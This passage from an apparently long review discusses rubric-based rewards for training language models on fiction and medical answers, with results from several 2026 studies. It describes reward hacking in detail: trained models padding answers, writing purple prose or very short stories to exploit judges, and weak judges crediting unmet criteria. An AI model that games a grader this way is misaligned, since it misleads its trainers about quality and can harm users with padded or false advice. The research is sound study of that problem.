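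With β at 1, the mistake at the top lowers average quality about 2.5 times as much as the mistake at the bottom. With β at 0.1, it lowers it about 8,100 times as much. The loss is still small then, at one point, but it grows to about 8 points at a β of 0.01 and approaches 10 as β shrinks further. By then almost all the texts the model writes are of quality 90, which the judge wrongly scores as the best. A judge that gave the whole top tenth the same reward would do less harm, because the model would then write texts from across that tenth, with an average quality of 95.

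This makes flaw lists look less useful for heavy training than their accuracy suggests. The judge has to rank bad drafts below good ones, and a flaw list can often do that. But ranking two bad drafts against each other adds almost nothing, and the remaining gains come from ranking drafts that have few flaws left to count.

### Asking what separates two great answers

Zhang and colleagues try to improve rubrics where, according to the theorem, it matters. A language model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, then compares two strong answers and adds or rewrites criteria to capture how they differ. In the full version, the model repeats this comparison with the two answers that score highest under the latest rubric.

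One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. After the comparison, the rubric included a criterion that the answer call for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The rubrics were used to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and its answers were compared with those of a stronger version of the same model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. The good answers came from a small Gemini model, the great ones from a larger Gemini model, and the varied ones from 16 leading models.

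| Rubric used in training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Refined with four pairs of great, varied answers | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

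Better answers produced better rubrics in all three areas. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which was deliberate but could inflate the gains. Scores also rose on separate health and finance tests that use criteria written by experts. With the unrefined rubrics, the performance of the model being trained peaked early and then fell. Refining the rubrics delayed this reward over-optimisation but didn't prevent it.

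Comparing great answers rather than merely good ones also led the model to break complex criteria into parts more often, and to add penalties or correct errors less often. The differences were mostly modest, but they are what we'd expect if flaws are more useful for telling weak answers apart than for telling strong ones apart.

The refined rubrics were still poor at comparing stronger answers. On pairs of these, the original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the best refined ones 49.2%. Ties counted as wrong, so these rubrics weren't necessarily worse than guessing. On pairs of weaker answers, the original rubrics were already 66.2% accurate.

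None of this was tested on literary prose. Zhang and colleagues excluded creative writing from their curated general prompts because they wanted questions with an objectively better answer, and a request for a bedtime story can have many good answers.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do include writing in *RubricHub*. They describe a "supervision ceiling effect", in which coarse criteria give every decent answer a high score. Their remedy is similar, in that several models write criteria for each prompt, and then one compares two top answers to find what makes an excellent answer exceptional. The collection covers about 110,000 prompts, with more than 30 criteria for a typical writing prompt. Qwen3-235B, a large model, averages only about 0.6 out of 1, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. However, low scores don't show that the criteria measure merit, since requiring every story to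 rhyme would also produce low scores.

A 14-billion-parameter model was trained first to imitate answers that scored well on the rubrics and then with reinforcement learning. Its average score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 36.0 to 70.4, compared with 64.6 for the developer's own chat version. Imitation alone reached 66.9 and reinforcement learning alone 62.9, so copying good texts, rather than the rubric reward, may account for much of the gain.

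### Making hard criteria count for more

Another approach keeps the criteria and changes how to add them up. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing and call the result Rubric Response Theory. Exam questions vary in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones, and the method treats criteria in the same way:

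probability that a draft of quality z passes = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The difficulty b is the quality at which a draft has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises around b. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion, and training keeps updating it. The draft's reward is the quality z that best fits all its passes and failures, assuming beforehand that most drafts are near average.

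Suppose a rubric has two easy criteria, avoiding clichés and avoiding padding, and a hard one, containing a fresh image. The dull bakery passage meets only the two easy ones. Another draft avoids clichés and has a fresh image but contains some padding. With one point per criterion, they tie at 2 out of 3. Now suppose each easy criterion has a difficulty of −1, the hard one has a difficulty of 2, and all three have a discrimination of 1. If quality has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the dull passage scores 0.29 and the other draft 0.38.

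That is the right result if the image is good. If the image is the thunder sentence and the judge wrongly accepts it, the method rewards the mistake more than an ordinary rubric would. Discrimination offers some protection, because if drafts judged to have fresh images do no better on the other criteria, the method should learn to give the fresh-image criterion little influence.

But the same protection could suppress a real merit. The method assumes that one underlying quality makes a draft more likely to pass every criterion. Longinus describes Demosthenes as overwhelmingly intense but lacking five other merits that Hypereides has. If most intense drafts also lacked those other merits, the method would treat intensity as a poor guide to quality. Yazdani and colleagues accept that a rubric whose criteria trade off against each other might need more than one measure of quality.

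In tests on medical, scientific and general prompts, one base model satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with this method than with ordinary GRPO. For two other base models, the method made almost no difference (−0.2 and +0.1). It produced fewer ties, which is useful because all the drafts in a group received the same verdict on 52% to 80% of criteria. But it can't help once every draft passes every criterion, because identical verdicts always lead to the same estimate of quality.

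### Replacing the criteria that every draft passes

Nobody has to keep using the same rubric once every draft passes it. In the worked example, a second check that passes the best 40% of the remaining texts would raise the worst passing text from 0.6 to 0.84, and a third like it would raise it to about 0.94. The model would then write close to its best nearly every time.

This could also look very much like a higher ceiling. A base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but in training it can learn only from drafts it writes. The checks make writing that was once too rare to learn from common enough to reward. A text from the top 0.1% appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 drafts at first, in 3.9% after one check, and in 9.5% after two.

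*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a renewed rubric on scripts for short videos. Whenever all eight drafts earned full marks on a criterion, a language model compared the drafts and replaced only that criterion with one about a remaining difference. The researchers tried replacements that describe a desired quality, ones that describe a flaw, and a mixture. GPT-5.4 then scored the final scripts from 0 to 100 on 12 fixed measures.

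| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric | 72.0 |
| Replacements describing merits | 74.0 |
| Mixed replacements | 74.6 |
| Replacements describing flaws | 75.8 |

Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model wrote each one. The majority preferred the script from the model trained on new flaws in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed-rubric model in 13. On a general writing benchmark, the model trained on new flaws scored 8.34 out of 10, barely above the fixed-rubric model's 8.26.

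Replacing the criteria worked, especially for flaws. New flaw criteria separated previously tied drafts 78% of the time, compared with 68% for new merit criteria, and later drafts were less likely to all pass the flaw criteria. This supports the idea that flaws are easier to check, but counts against the idea that a model soon runs out of flaws to fix. The distinction between flaws and merits is also blurry here, because many of the new criteria concerned concrete detail or whether a scene had any function in the story. The dull bakery passage lacks both, and an editor could call that a flaw or a missing merit.

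In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the elements that the prompt required, so the replacement criterion tested whether the story explained its supernatural events. One script revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, and it got zero because this left the haunting unexplained. That script may have been weak, but Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* might well fail the same criterion, because it never settles whether its ghosts are real.

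*RuACT* describes a gentler way to renew a rubric, which is to split a criterion that every draft passes into finer ones that share its weight. On medical questions, this raised the reward's agreement with an independent judge from 57.7% to 60.8%. The method also handles criteria that every draft fails. Stating such a criterion in the prompt raised the success rate from 1% to 91%, so the model could already meet it but rarely did. The method then trains the model to meet it without the reminder. A model told to include a fresh image will probably include one too, but the image may be like the thunder.

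The reply holds only if the drafts still differ, the judge can tell which of two strong drafts is better, and it can turn the difference into a criterion for drafts that don't exist yet. The last is probably the hardest for fiction. Suppose the judge compares the dull bakery passage with the scene between Marta and her mother, and rightly prefers the scene. "A character repeats a dead parent's words" is easy to check, but rewarding it would soon produce hundreds of stories that do the same. "The ending gives an earlier line a new meaning" is better, but the judge needs taste to apply it, and plenty of excellent stories don't do it. A criterion taken from one good answer about the girl with the blood clot also fits the next, because any good answer should mention the scan, but there is no equivalent detail that every good story about Marta should include.

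## Training on rubrics that score both merits and flaws

A rubric can name merits in general terms, such as a distinctive voice, and leave the judge to recognise them in each draft, even though no single detail makes every story about Marta good. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) used such a rubric, with six merits and ten flaws, to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash worked out a prompt that could have led to each of 1,388 stories from published anthologies, and it also acted as the judge during training. One run took about two days on four processors and cost just under $500.

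### Six merits and ten flaws

| Merit | Points | Flaw | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story arc, pacing and ending | 20 | Incoherence and contradictions | 20 |
| Concrete setting and scenes | 20 | Drift and padding | 20 |
| Use of the prompt | 15 | Overwrought language | 20 |
| Depth of character | 15 | Breaking the prompt's rules | 15 |
| Distinctive voice | 15 | Stock phrases and templates | 15 |
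| Themes and subtext | 15 | Summary in place of scenes | 15 |
| | | Over-explanation | 15 |
| | | Poor dialogue | 15 |
| | | Mechanical errors | 8 |
| | | Predictability | 8 |

The judge can also add a bonus or subtract a penalty of up to 8 points for anything the other items miss:

score = merits − flaws + bonus − penalty

The best possible score is 108 and the worst is −159.

The judge's instructions define merits as achievements of the whole story and flaws as failures that a reader can usually locate. The judge must quote the text for every flaw it marks. A voice score of 13 to 15 points requires a strong, memorable style, and avoiding stock phrases isn't enough for a high score. The dull bakery passage would therefore lose few points for flaws but also earn few for merits.

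Scoring merits can change which story wins. Suppose one story earns 80 points for merits and loses 30 for flaws, while a cleaner but duller one earns 45 and loses 5. The duller story wins by 25 points if only flaws count, but loses 50 to 40 when merits are included. Longinus ranked Homer above Apollonius, who made fewer errors, for much the same reason.

The judge also has instructions to treat a purposeful and effective choice as craft, even if it looks like a flaw. Under that rule, it wouldn't penalize Marta's "It was cold as ice" in the scene with her mother, provided the judge recognizes why she says it.

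The bonus is the most unusual item because it doesn't specify what to look for. To award it, the judge must name an effect at a particular point in the story and explain why none of the six merits covers it. Isenberg would have little reason to object, since the judge finds the justification after reading. But the bonus is worth only 8 points, and it doesn't count if a story's flaws total more than half its merits.

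### Purple prose and very short stories

When Rajendhran and colleagues trained models towards the merits, the models began to write purple prose, probably because adding metaphors is the easiest way to look distinctive and vivid. In response, the researchers added the item on overwrought language. It applies even when every metaphor is good, if there are so many that reading becomes tiring, so an editor can't always mark this flaw by underlining a particular phrase.

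The penalty seems to have kept purple prose from getting worse without fixing it. GPT-5.4 scored the trained model on a second set of criteria, EQ-Bench Longform, where higher scores for flaws are worse. Purple prose fell only from 15.5 out of 20 before training to 14.5 afterwards, while amateurishness fell from 11.6 to 5.3. GPT-5.4's own stories scored 6.8 for purple prose.

Short stories caused the opposite problem. A story with fewer sentences gives the judge fewer places to find a flaw, so short drafts scored too well. In the extreme case, a story that consists only of "Marta unlocked the bakery at four" has almost nothing to mark down. The researchers subtracted a penalty for missing the requested length and then multiplied the result by

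length factor = max(0.15, √(words written ÷ words requested))

Suppose a prompt asks for 2,000 words and a 500-word draft earns 65 of a possible 108 points, or 0.60. The length penalty subtracts 0.56 and the length factor halves the remainder, so the reward is 0.02.

Credit for avoiding flaws can even put a model that writes very badly ahead of a better one. For comparison, Rajendhran and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B only to imitate the anthology stories. Its stories averaged 2.7 out of 20 for coherence, yet the standard EQ-Bench Longform formula gave it 41.9 and the untrained model 32.2. The formula gives five times the usual weight to avoiding forced metaphors, and the imitator's stories had hardly any. With equal weights, the imitator scored 26.0 and the untrained model 42.6.

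### A human story in every group

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, and Rajendhran and colleagues were also concerned that drafts would earn increasingly similar scores and that learning would slow down. They describe this as a risk and don't report how far the scores converged. Their remedy, human-reference injection, adds the published story to the group. The model writes five drafts for each prompt, the judge scores all six texts, and the human story's advantage is

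α × (human story's reward − drafts' mean reward) ÷ drafts' standard deviation

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 of 160 training steps. The mean and standard deviation come from the model's drafts alone, so a very good human story doesn't make all the drafts look bad.

Suppose the drafts earn 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the human story earns 0.64. At full weight, the human story's advantage is +0.79 and the best draft's is +1.41. If the five drafts' scores are later evenly spaced from 0.48 to 0.52, the best draft still gets +1.41, but the human story gets +3.96. The human story therefore has more influence as the drafts' scores become more alike. If the drafts' mean score exceeds the human story's score, the human story's advantage turns negative, and training makes the model less likely to produce the human text.

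The table compares the versions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Story Quality is the rubric used in training, and EQ-Bench Creative uses different prompts and criteria.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Story Quality | Story Quality, 8,000 to 12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform | EQ-Bench Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 | 59.2 |
| Imitation only | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
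| Rubric reward, no human story | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| Rubric reward with human story | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

The rubric reward accounts for 31.2 of the 33.6 points gained on Story Quality, and the human story adds the other 2.4. On the longest stories, the human story adds 6.4 points. Each version was trained only once, so the 2.4-point difference could easily be chance. Both rubric-trained versions were still improving when training stopped, which suggests that similar scores weren't yet hindering training much.

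The final model's merit score rose from 63.4 to 78.1 points, and the points it lost for flaws fell from 45.0 to 26.1. It gained 40% of the merit points it had been missing and cut its flaw losses by 42%. Most of the drop in flaws came early in training, while merits kept rising later. This is decent evidence that rewarding merits still helps after the easy flaws have gone. But the researchers didn't train a version on flaws alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the merit items.

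### What readers noticed

Two people with experience in copy-editing or freelance writing rated 60 texts without knowing which model wrote them. The texts came from 20 prompts, each answered by the trained model, the untrained model and Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times as large. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model won 67.5% of its comparisons with the untrained model and 51.2% of its comparisons with Qwen3.5-27B. The raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.36), and some prompts asked for things like a wedding speech rather than a story.

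Raters praised the trained model's voice and atmosphere and how well it followed the prompt. They also found its language heavy and complained of contradictions and confusing transitions. One rater enjoyed a story that describes a hacker's first date as if it were a network connection, but wrote that "the good writing doesn't save the logical incoherence throughout the story."

The larger model tended to score higher for coherence and craft, and the trained model for voice, substance and often originality. We would expect the reverse if a rubric could not capture merits. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but the result is some evidence against the asymmetry.

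The automatic judges missed some of what bothered the readers. A model gave 5 out of 5 for coherence to a ghost story that measures rooms "in latency", while the two human readers gave it 3 and 2. One reader wrote, "Just bizarre. Not scary. Not a ghost story", though the other liked its creativity.

### Where the judge put the human stories

GPT-5.4 also scored published human stories on the same scale. They averaged 68.7, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.8 and the trained model at 52.1, but behind GPT-5.4's own stories at 72.4. In direct comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, human stories came third, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly ahead of the trained model.

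Both rankings may be biased. When Rajendhran and colleagues tried three judges on EQ-Bench Longform, GPT-5.4 ranked its own stories slightly above the human ones, while two Gemini models ranked the human ones first. Gemini 3 Flash had been the training judge, so the trained model may have learned to write what that judge scores highly. That can't fully explain the trained model's high rank, because Claude Sonnet 5 also placed it second, behind GPT-5.4, in a test of five models that didn't include human stories.

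### One criterion at a time

Rubric Curriculum RL, the method of Motwani and colleagues, uses 13 criteria, mostly merits such as emotional resonance and originality. The untrained model acts as the judge. It compares eight drafts in pairs on each criterion, and a draft's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Two drafts that both meet a criterion therefore can't both get the full reward for it. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with the newest carrying half the weight.

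Training moves on because a single merit is easy to overdo. When the researchers trained models on one criterion alone, such as character development, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. A fixed rubric had problems too. In one story from a model trained that way, a reporter covers small-town oddities for "\_\_+#", an error that none of the 13 criteria mentions.

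Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained version of Qwen3-4B to the untrained one 70.5% of the time. The next table gives win rates against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% |
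| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparison | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing drafts instead of scoring them. This fits the earlier finding that attorneys recognised good answers much better by comparison than by rubric. Adding criteria gradually helped only when combined with comparison, where it kept the model improving past 1,000 steps.

Motwani and colleagues ordered the criteria as a teacher might, starting with following the prompt and ending with originality. Three random orders did as well or better, with win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. A small model evidently doesn't need to master plot before learning from a reward for originality.

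### Rubrics for each prompt

A different approach gives each prompt its own rubric. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics from RubricHub, Li and colleagues' collection. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score on a broad writing benchmark from 56.1 to 70.9, but the coherence and style of its creative writing became worse than before training, according to an automatic evaluation. The same training left the larger Qwen3-14B's score on a creative-writing benchmark almost unchanged, at about 65.

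To try to improve the model further, RISE-RL finds up to five important criteria that the drafts often miss, adds them to the prompt as hints, and generates more drafts. It keeps only those that score above the ordinary drafts' mean reward, then trains the model to write them without the hints. After a while the hints stop and ordinary training continues. This raised the 14B model's creative-writing score from 64.9 to 71.0. In a separate test, it raised the 4B model's score for variety in creative writing by 5.8%.

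The group's mean excludes the hinted drafts, just as *POLARIS* excludes the human stories. This separation seems to matter, since the 14B model's score fell to 42.8 with an earlier method that mixed hinted and ordinary drafts in one group. Language models judged all of these creative-writing tests.

*Writer-R1* uses a language model to propose 15 to 20 qualities for each prompt, merge them into 5 to 8, and describe what each score means. The writing model receives this rubric before it starts. After supervised training, a 4B model scored 0.725 with no rubrics, 0.719 with rubrics written in one step, and 0.816 with the multi-step rubrics. Reinforcement learning then raised the 0.816 score to 0.863.

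Four experts who judged anonymous answers also saw an improvement, from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4B model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8B one. But only one of the benchmark's six areas is literature and art, and the others include finance and law. Some of the gain may also come from giving the writing model clearer instructions rather than from making it a better writer.

According to Rajendhran and colleagues, a training method called RLMR combines a trained reward model for writing with separate checks for hard constraints. Nobody has to list the merits, but the result depends on what the reward model has learned.

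### Did the best stories improve?

| Recipe | People's judgement, trained model against untrained | Models' judgement, trained model against untrained | Best and worst outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS | Won 67.5% (two raters) | 52.1 against 18.5 | A plot of the spread, but results stated as averages |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | Won 70.5% (three annotators) | Won 73.9% | Averages only |
| RISE-RL, 14B | None | 71.0 against 64.9 | Averages only |
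| Writer-R1, 8B | 0.741 against 0.592 (four experts) | 0.871 against 0.713 | Averages only |

Huang and colleagues trained their model, Rubicon, on a large bank of rubrics. The gain they reported is also an average, and it came from an automatic judge. None of these figures shows whether the worst writing or the best writing improved, and neither does a win rate. If a model stopped writing the worst 41% of its stories and otherwise wrote as before, readers who always picked the better story would prefer its new stories to its old ones 70.5% of the time, which is the figure Motwani and colleagues report. Real readers make mistakes, so the true improvement was probably larger, but it could still have come entirely from writing fewer bad stories.

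In *POLARIS*, the results by story length give the best indication of how training affected the weakest writing. Training raised the model's average score by 55.9 points on the longest stories, where the untrained model did worst, and by 16.8 points on the shortest, where it did best. These are averages for groups of prompts, not percentiles, but they suggest that training helped most where the writing was weakest.

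Comparisons with larger models are better evidence of whether training raised the quality of a model's best stories. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the untrained Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-14B only 1.8% of the time, and Rubric Curriculum RL raised this to 27.9%. In the same test, the trained model beat its untrained version 73.9% of the time, which it could have done just by avoiding the worst 48% of the stories the untrained model wrote. But avoiding those stories would at most have roughly doubled its win rate against Qwen3-14B, to about 3.5%. Judging by GPT-5.2's ratings, the trained model must therefore have often written stories of a quality that the untrained model rarely reached.

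I think this is the strongest evidence in these studies that the best writing a small model can produce improved. But the larger model still won 72.1% of the time, so the small one mostly moved closer to what models in the same family could already do.

The four recipes in the table trained models of at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models. Motwani and colleagues found that their method worked better as models grew, with win rates against the untrained versions rising from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. They expect this to continue at the largest scales, and it may, but they also prove a result that shows what could stop it. When a judge picks one of two drafts, the expected gain in quality over a single draft is

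average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − ½)

Accuracy here gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. If two drafts differ by 10 points on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, using the judge's choice gains an average of 2 points over picking at random. If they differ by 2 points and the judge is right 55% of the time, the gain is 0.1 points. A very strong model may be closer to the second case, because its drafts may all be good and the remaining differences hard to judge.

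A judge may not need to write better than the model it trains. When Gemini 3 Flash compared outputs, it ranked the *POLARIS* model above itself. GPT-5.4's scores are less clear. It scored the *POLARIS* model higher than Gemini 3 Flash on the training rubric (52.1 to 48.5) but lower on EQ-Bench Longform (59.8 to 63.2).

Human-reference injection might not help the strongest models. GPT-5.4 scored its own stories higher on average than the published ones. If it judged its own training, a human story would on average get a negative advantage, which would train it to write less like a published author. The exception would be the longest stories, where GPT-5.4 gave its own 59.5 and the human ones 71.4.

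## Factual answers, where flaws are harder to list than merits

Suppose a customer with coeliac disease asks a chatbot whether they can eat Marta's rye bread. A doctor could write a rubric before reading any answer. It would require the answer to say no, explain that rye contains gluten, and suggest gluten-free bread from a kitchen that uses only gluten-free flour.

> No. Rye contains gluten. Look for gluten-free bread from a bakery that keeps wheat and rye flour out of that kitchen.

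> No. Rye contains gluten, and people in northern Europe have baked with it for centuries. Look for gluten-free bread from a bakery that keeps wheat and rye flour out of that kitchen. If you miss the taste of rye, try a rye sourdough, because fermentation removes the gluten.

Both answers earn full marks, but the advice about sourdough is false and could make the customer ill. The doctor could add an item about sourdough, but the next answer might recommend spelt, which also contains gluten. The merits are easy to list here, but there are too many possible flaws to list.

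### More complete and less liked

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this problem in medicine and science. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on machine-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then assessed its answers with and without the rubrics.

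The weak judge often credited answers for criteria they did not meet. Typically, it accepted an answer that did only one of the two things a criterion required. Of the medical criteria it newly credited at each checkpoint, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

But the stronger judge didn't solve the problem. With the rubric, the three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the base model's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

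| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the contents of the rubrics explain this. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% rewarded the absence of something, such as an error. After training, the answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up 14.9 points, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down 2.0 points. They also became nearly three times as long.

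The researchers say that this evidence is correlational. As the model met more presence criteria, its answers became longer and contained more false claims, but nobody had changed the rubrics to test whether the answers would change. The share of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of presence criteria met, so the extra errors came mostly from making more claims. The judges' correctness scale is based on errors per answer, so a longer answer can lose marks even if its sentences are just as accurate. Their instructions also favour a short, accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes, which is sensible for medical advice but probably helped the base model.

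### Putting the flaws on the list

The 90.2% describes the rubrics as written and doesn't show whether they could have included more flaws. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to add the missing flaws, using the same small model and medical rubrics from the same collection. When trained with ordinary rubrics, the model sometimes kept writing after it had finished its answer. It answered a question about a cough, signed off with "Stay well!", and then answered the question again. It also solved a physics problem correctly and then added a "verification" that contradicted its result.

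The table shows how often GPT-5.4 preferred each trained model to the base model. HealthBench is a separate set of medical conversations.

| Reward | RubricHub medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Flaws listed in advance for each prompt | 20.7% | 32.6% |
| Every sentence checked for need and truth | 44.0% | 63.4% |
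| The same check, with need worked out from the rubric | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Naming the flaws wasn't difficult, since these criteria describe nearly everything wrong with the cough answer. But each was one item on a long list, so a model could gain more by adding facts than it lost by failing both.

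The last three rows use a different reward:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

Coverage is the share of the rubric's weight that the answer earns. In the last two rows, precision is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. An answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5, so higher coverage can't make up for a large share of unnecessary or incorrect sentences.

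For the row with listed flaws, a language model compared answers before training and wrote precision criteria for each prompt. Checking every sentence worked much better than using this list, even though precision had the same role in the formula. This supports the view that flaws in factual answers are hard to list in advance. However, when Ryu and colleagues gave the final judge different instructions, the list did slightly better on the RubricHub prompts, 88.6% to 84.6%.

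*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation. When scores on separate criteria are added up, a model can miss the most important decision and win the points back with easy extras. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model and scored it on criteria written by doctors and not used in training. Its score fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 afterwards. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that message, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek emergency care in a long answer.

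The researchers then grouped the same training criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. This is good evidence for Zou and Xu's objection to adding up separate scores, but most of the loss remains unexplained.

A general criterion can also help if it carries enough weight. The researchers added one that required answers to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was between a fifth and a half of the original list's total, and it raised the score from 26.0 to 34.2. But the training judge applied it badly. A stronger judge checked a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed the criterion, and disagreed with 52% of those failures.

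### Training that made answers shorter

Rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained another 4-billion-parameter model on prompts with complicated instructions, for which experts had written an average of 7.4 criteria each. By the best checkpoint, the average answer had shrunk by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733. The rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

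This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts they used to measure the gain. Answer length showed no steady trend during training. When a second judge scored newly generated answers, the improvement was only 0.023, which could be chance.

Still, the result shows that rubrics don't always make answers longer. The largest improvements were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, which a model can't usually meet by adding another paragraph. The lists were also much shorter than typical medical rubrics, which have around 30 items, so there were fewer points to collect. Nobody has tested whether either difference explains the shorter answers.

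### What a rubric can list

The two asymmetries look contradictory only if we assume that flaws and merits are different kinds of thing to check. A feature is easy to put on a rubric when someone can describe it before reading the text and a judge can then point to it. Flaws and merits can both be like that:

| | Easy to list in advance | Hard to list in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer about rye bread | Merit: says that rye contains gluten | Flaw: recommends rye sourdough for a false reason |
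| Story about Marta | Flaw: describes the weather as "cold as ice" | Merit: gives "cold as ice" a new meaning in the last line |

Almost every good answer about rye and coeliac disease will mention gluten, but no sentence has to appear in every good story about Marta. Editors can compile lists of clichés because the same ones recur across stories, whereas the possible errors in a factual answer change with the question.

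A flaw can be local and still be hard to check for. The sentence about sourdough is as easy to underline as a cliché, but a rubric writer who hasn't thought of that mistake can only ask for "no false claims". The judge then needs knowledge of fermentation to apply the criterion, much as it needs taste to apply Sibley's word "vivid".

Wording a criterion as a merit or a flaw does not change how easy it is to check. "Says that rye contains gluten" and "fails to say that rye contains gluten" are the same test. Flaws are also not always harder to list than merits. A doctor can list some dangerous errors in advance, such as telling a patient to stop taking a vital drug, and no list of facts captures the merit of a clear explanation.

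*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this in four fields. The researchers added the name of a rubric item, without any analysis, to the untrained model's answers. This raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine but by only 1.3 in writing, which could be chance. We'd expect this if mentioning something is enough to meet many medical criteria but few writing criteria. Science was an exception among the factual fields. Naming an item gained nothing there because the criteria asked for things like a full derivation, which is easy to specify but takes work to produce.

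The theory doesn't explain all of that study's results. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing, not far below the 22.7 in medicine, so padding was rewarded in writing too. Yet after training, scores for focus, fit and care with claims rose by 16.0 points in writing and fell by 28.9 in medicine. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

A list can also distort qualities it doesn't mention. A model can score higher by adding more, as the medical models did, if the list contains mostly things to include, or by writing less if it contains mostly things to avoid. *POLARIS* ran into both problems, the first as purple prose and the second as very short stories.

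### The price of padding

Judges often miss padding, though it ought to be easy to check in any kind of text. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash assess the length of 100 chatbot answers. It identified 14 of the 20 that were too short but only 2 of the 14 that were too long, and it rated 11 of the overlong ones just right. The test was small, and it was artificial because a language model had written both the answers and their labels.

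A judge that notices padding must still decide how much it matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared 300 pairs of science answers and preferred the rubric-trained model's answer in 262. When the researchers asked it separately whether those preferred answers avoided repetition and unhelpful material, it passed at most 1% of them, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It evidently detected the padding but gave more weight to the extra completeness. Of the same 300 pairs, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 151 and the trained model's in 15.

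Penalizing length is simpler, but it treats all sentences alike. A penalty per character would lower the score of the customer's answer as much for a necessary warning about flour as for an equally long remark about northern Europe. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an attempt to correct for length. The researchers asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, measured how scores changed with length, and used the result to adjust the scores of ten models. They warn that this doesn't remove the effect of length, partly because asking for more detail also changes what an answer contains.

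Limiting the length of answers doesn't work well either. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but the model didn't get much better at choosing what to leave out, and the score on the doctors' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

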